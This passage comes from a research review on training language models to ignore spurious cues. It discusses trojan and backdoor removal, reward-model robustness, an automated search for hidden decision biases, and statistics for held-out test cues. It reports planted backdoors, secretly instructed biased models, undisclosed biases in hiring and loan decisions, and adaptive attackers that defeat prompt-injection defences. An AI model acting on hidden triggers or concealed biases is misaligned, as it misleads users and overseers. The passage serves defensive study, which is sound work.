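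Casper and colleagues tested LAT on *trojans*, triggers planted in the training data to make a model misbehave. A trojan is much like an unlisted cue, because the later training never includes the trigger. They also tested an image classifier on 18 kinds of attack that were absent from its training. They compared methods by the best trade-offs each achieved between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. LAT improved these trade-offs 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of the image, and about 1% for a text classifier that recognises descriptions of injuries.

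Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama 2 7B, the largest model they tested, in two experiments with different training data. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better than standard adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. Both methods entrenched a trojan under some settings.

LAT doesn't need a list of cues, but someone must choose which layer to perturb and how large the perturbation should be. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing performance on clean and attacked data, but someone who doesn't know the attack may not be able to make that comparison. They also found no principled way to choose the size. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to 66 statements about personality traits, including sycophancy and malice. The training mentions no specific harms, though someone still has to choose the traits.

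### Listing what should matter

Another option is to list the genuine features and treat everything else as spurious. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models, which score responses so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models often give higher scores to long or neatly formatted responses because these were common among the preferred responses in their training data.

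Their method, Crome, asks a language model which attributes make a response good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then adds two kinds of pairs to the training data:

- *Causal pairs* contain a response and a copy in which one of these attributes is better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better one.
- *Neutral pairs* usually contain two responses attached to an unrelated question. The reward model learns to score them equally.

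Suppose one answer to the planet question is long and formatted, and another is short and plain. Both would be useless as answers to a question about baking bread, so neither should score higher there. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to identify length or formatting as a spurious cue.

A version of Crome based on Gemma 2 9B chose the better response 87.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. The held-out test, reWordBench, applies 23 changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing, odd punctuation and irrelevant code. Crome was not trained on these changes, but it did better than both alternatives on 21 of the 23.

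The changes still affected Crome. Its accuracy was about 20% lower, in relative terms, on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Much of Crome's advantage therefore came from being more accurate to begin with.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove a result for an idealised version of the method. The main sampling term in its error grows with

√(log(k + l)/m),

where k is the number of genuine attributes, l the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited examples. With 10 genuine attributes, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious ones would only about double the number of examples needed to keep this term the same. This is a very encouraging result for unlisted cues, but it assumes that each edit changes exactly one genuine attribute and nothing else. It also assumes that changing a genuine attribute doesn't alter any spurious one. In practice, a clearer answer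 is often longer too, which is one reason for the neutral pairs. All the versions with neutral pairs did better than the version with only causal pairs.

Crome also depends on the language model naming the right attributes. If the language model omits one, no causal pair trains the reward model to value that attribute, and neutral pairs may train the reward model to ignore differences in it. Joshi and He found a similar problem with genuine features that editors did not change. Crome keeps the original preference data in its training set, which should reduce the risk. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, to name the attributes and write the edits, Crome still won on 18 of the 23 changes.

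### Searching for cues automatically

The list of cues can also grow. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for features that affect a model's decisions but that the model rarely mentions as reasons. It works as follows:

1. Group the inputs by similarity and show 30 varied examples to a language model, which suggests features that might affect the decision.
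2. Have a language model write two versions of each input, one with more of the feature and one with less, and discard features whose edits change something else as well.
3. Give both versions to the model under test and count how often its decision changes in each direction.
4. Drop any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.
5. Repeat with more inputs until the effect is statistically clear or unlikely to become so.

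Testing many features at the usual 5% threshold would produce false alarms, so the search divides the threshold by the number of features. With 100 features, the threshold for each would be 0.05%.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found effects of gender and race that researchers had already identified by hand, as well as effects of other cues that were new. QwQ-32B, for example, was 4 points more likely to interview applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally. Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions on two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion, and cited the same debt figures to justify both.

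To measure how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The search detected 85% of these planted biases, and missed the rest because it wrongly concluded that the model had mentioned them. The 85% is therefore little guide to how well the search handles biases that the suggesting model would never think of, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge it can't find. Repeated runs help a little. In five runs on the same loan task, the search found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency four times.

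Someone still has to decide whether each feature is spurious. Speaking Spanish may be a legitimate advantage for some jobs. If it isn't, the paired inputs can already be used for consistency training. RMCT might suit this because it could equalise acceptance rates between two versions of an application without needing a clean version. Arcuschin and colleagues detect these features but don't train against them, so this remains untested.

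Pres and colleagues suggest having a model write prompts that it predicts will make it break a given rule, then answer them. Developers would keep the prompts that did make it break the rule and train against them. This could find cues that people would miss, but only if the model can predict its own failures.

### What a good transfer test includes

All these methods need testing on cues that played no part in training. A good test holds out whole families of cues. If a model has trained on users' guesses, testing it on new wordings of a guess reveals little about how it will handle solved examples or misleading arguments. With several families, developers can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each family. They should also vary the position of the cues, since some methods work much less well when a familiar cue appears in a new place.

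The test should measure each cue's effect before training, because a cue that never influenced the original model can't show whether anything transferred. It also needs a self-training control. Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on clean prompts alone achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue, so most of that improvement didn't depend on wrapped prompts.

Some cues in the test should call for the opposite response, such as correct hints, good evidence or harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Otherwise a model could pass by ignoring everyone or refusing everything. A fixed preference for one answer, like Gemma's preference for D after RMCT, can also let a model pass. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried a stricter measure, which treated every wrong answer as following the cue and excluded questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter.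 By this measure, RMCT removed only 18% of cue following for cues just after the options, compared with 36% for BCT.

Even reading off the answer can introduce errors. Many experimenters take the most likely first token as the model's answer, but Gupta and colleagues found that on up to a fifth of prompts, this token didn't match the answer the model wrote.

Developers should test the version they plan to release, because later training can change how well a model ignores cues. When Gupta and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their trained models on ordinary instructions, all of them became more likely to follow cues, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model more likely to follow cues, and for Gemma this general effect could account for the whole loss.

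Looking inside the model would also help. Gupta and colleagues traced several kinds of cue to a small set of attention heads. After consistency training, they reset these heads to their clean-prompt values, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Cues were therefore still affecting the model through these heads, and an unlisted cue might be strong enough to cause errors in the same way.

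Researchers' expectations are a poor substitute for such tests. Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and only 14 of the 27 they scored came true. For example, they expected BCT to transfer best to held-out cues on Gemma, but RMCT transferred best. Their experiment has most features of a good test but lacks an attacker that adapts to the model.

### How many held-out cues are enough?

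Suppose a model passes on a cue if the cue changes fewer than 5% of its answers. Suppose also that the held-out cues are independent random draws from the population of cues the model will meet, and that the model fails on a share p of that population. The probability that it passes on all n held-out cues is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a perfect score is unlikely. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

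p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Held-out cues, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate for a new cue (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 8 | 31 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 59 | 5 |
| 299 | 1 |

A model that passes on all eight cues, the number that Chua and colleagues held out, could thus still fail on nearly a third of new ones. With one failure in eight, the bound on the failure rate rises to 47%, and a developer who wanted a bound of 5% would need 93 cues instead of 59. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, every held-out cue still had a BRR of at least 6% after BCT, so the model would have failed on all eight if the passing mark had been a BRR of 5%.

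Adding more questions doesn't reduce the number of cues needed. A thousand questions for each of eight cues would measure the effects of those eight very precisely, but the sample size would still be eight. Similarly, 59 paraphrases of "I think the answer is B" wouldn't count as 59 independent cues. The developer also can't use the held-out cues to choose the training settings, because that would mean picking whichever model happened to do well on them.

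The same idea appears in theories that treat environments as random draws, in contrast to the worst-case theorems about IRM. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) treats each training distribution as a task and aims to do well on a new task. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and test environments come from one distribution, and look for a predictor f that solves

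minimise t, subject to P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

Here R_e(f) is again the error in environment e. With α = 0.9, the aim is the lowest error limit that the predictor meets in at least 90% of environments. Setting α to 1 would require good performance in essentially every possible environment, which Eastwood and colleagues consider too cautious for most purposes.

They prove that the limit estimated from training data approaches the true one, given both many examples per environment and many environments. More examples improve the estimate of the error in each environment, and more environments improve the estimate of the share that meets the limit. In a transfer test, questions play the role of examples and cues play the role of environments.

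Eastwood and colleagues estimate how high the error might be in rare environments by fitting a smooth curve to the training errors. The curve extends beyond the worst error observed, and how far it extends depends on how they smooth it. Their choice of smoothing is therefore an assumption about unseen environments, much as the bound for cues relies on the assumption that researchers have sampled the right population.

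### When someone else chooses the cue

That assumption is hard to satisfy even without an attacker. Researchers usually pick held-out cues from the literature, so somebody has already noticed them. Sampling real conversations and searching them for influential features would come closer to a random draw, but it would miss cues that the search can't detect, and the sample would become less representative as users' habits change.

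If a model fails on only 5% of cues, an attacker who tries 45 at random has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁵) of finding at least one failure. But attackers have no reason to choose at random, and one who learned from each reply would probably need fewer attempts.

A test against deliberate manipulation should therefore include an attacker that adapts to the trained model, since such an attacker can reverse the ranking of methods. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) trained models to ignore instructions hidden in the text they were processing. On gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. The paper then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against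 BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

Testing with an adaptive attacker doesn't give an upper bound either, because a stronger attacker might succeed where this one failed. When an attack succeeds, developers can add its prompts to the training data, but those prompts are then listed cues, so the next test will need new ones.
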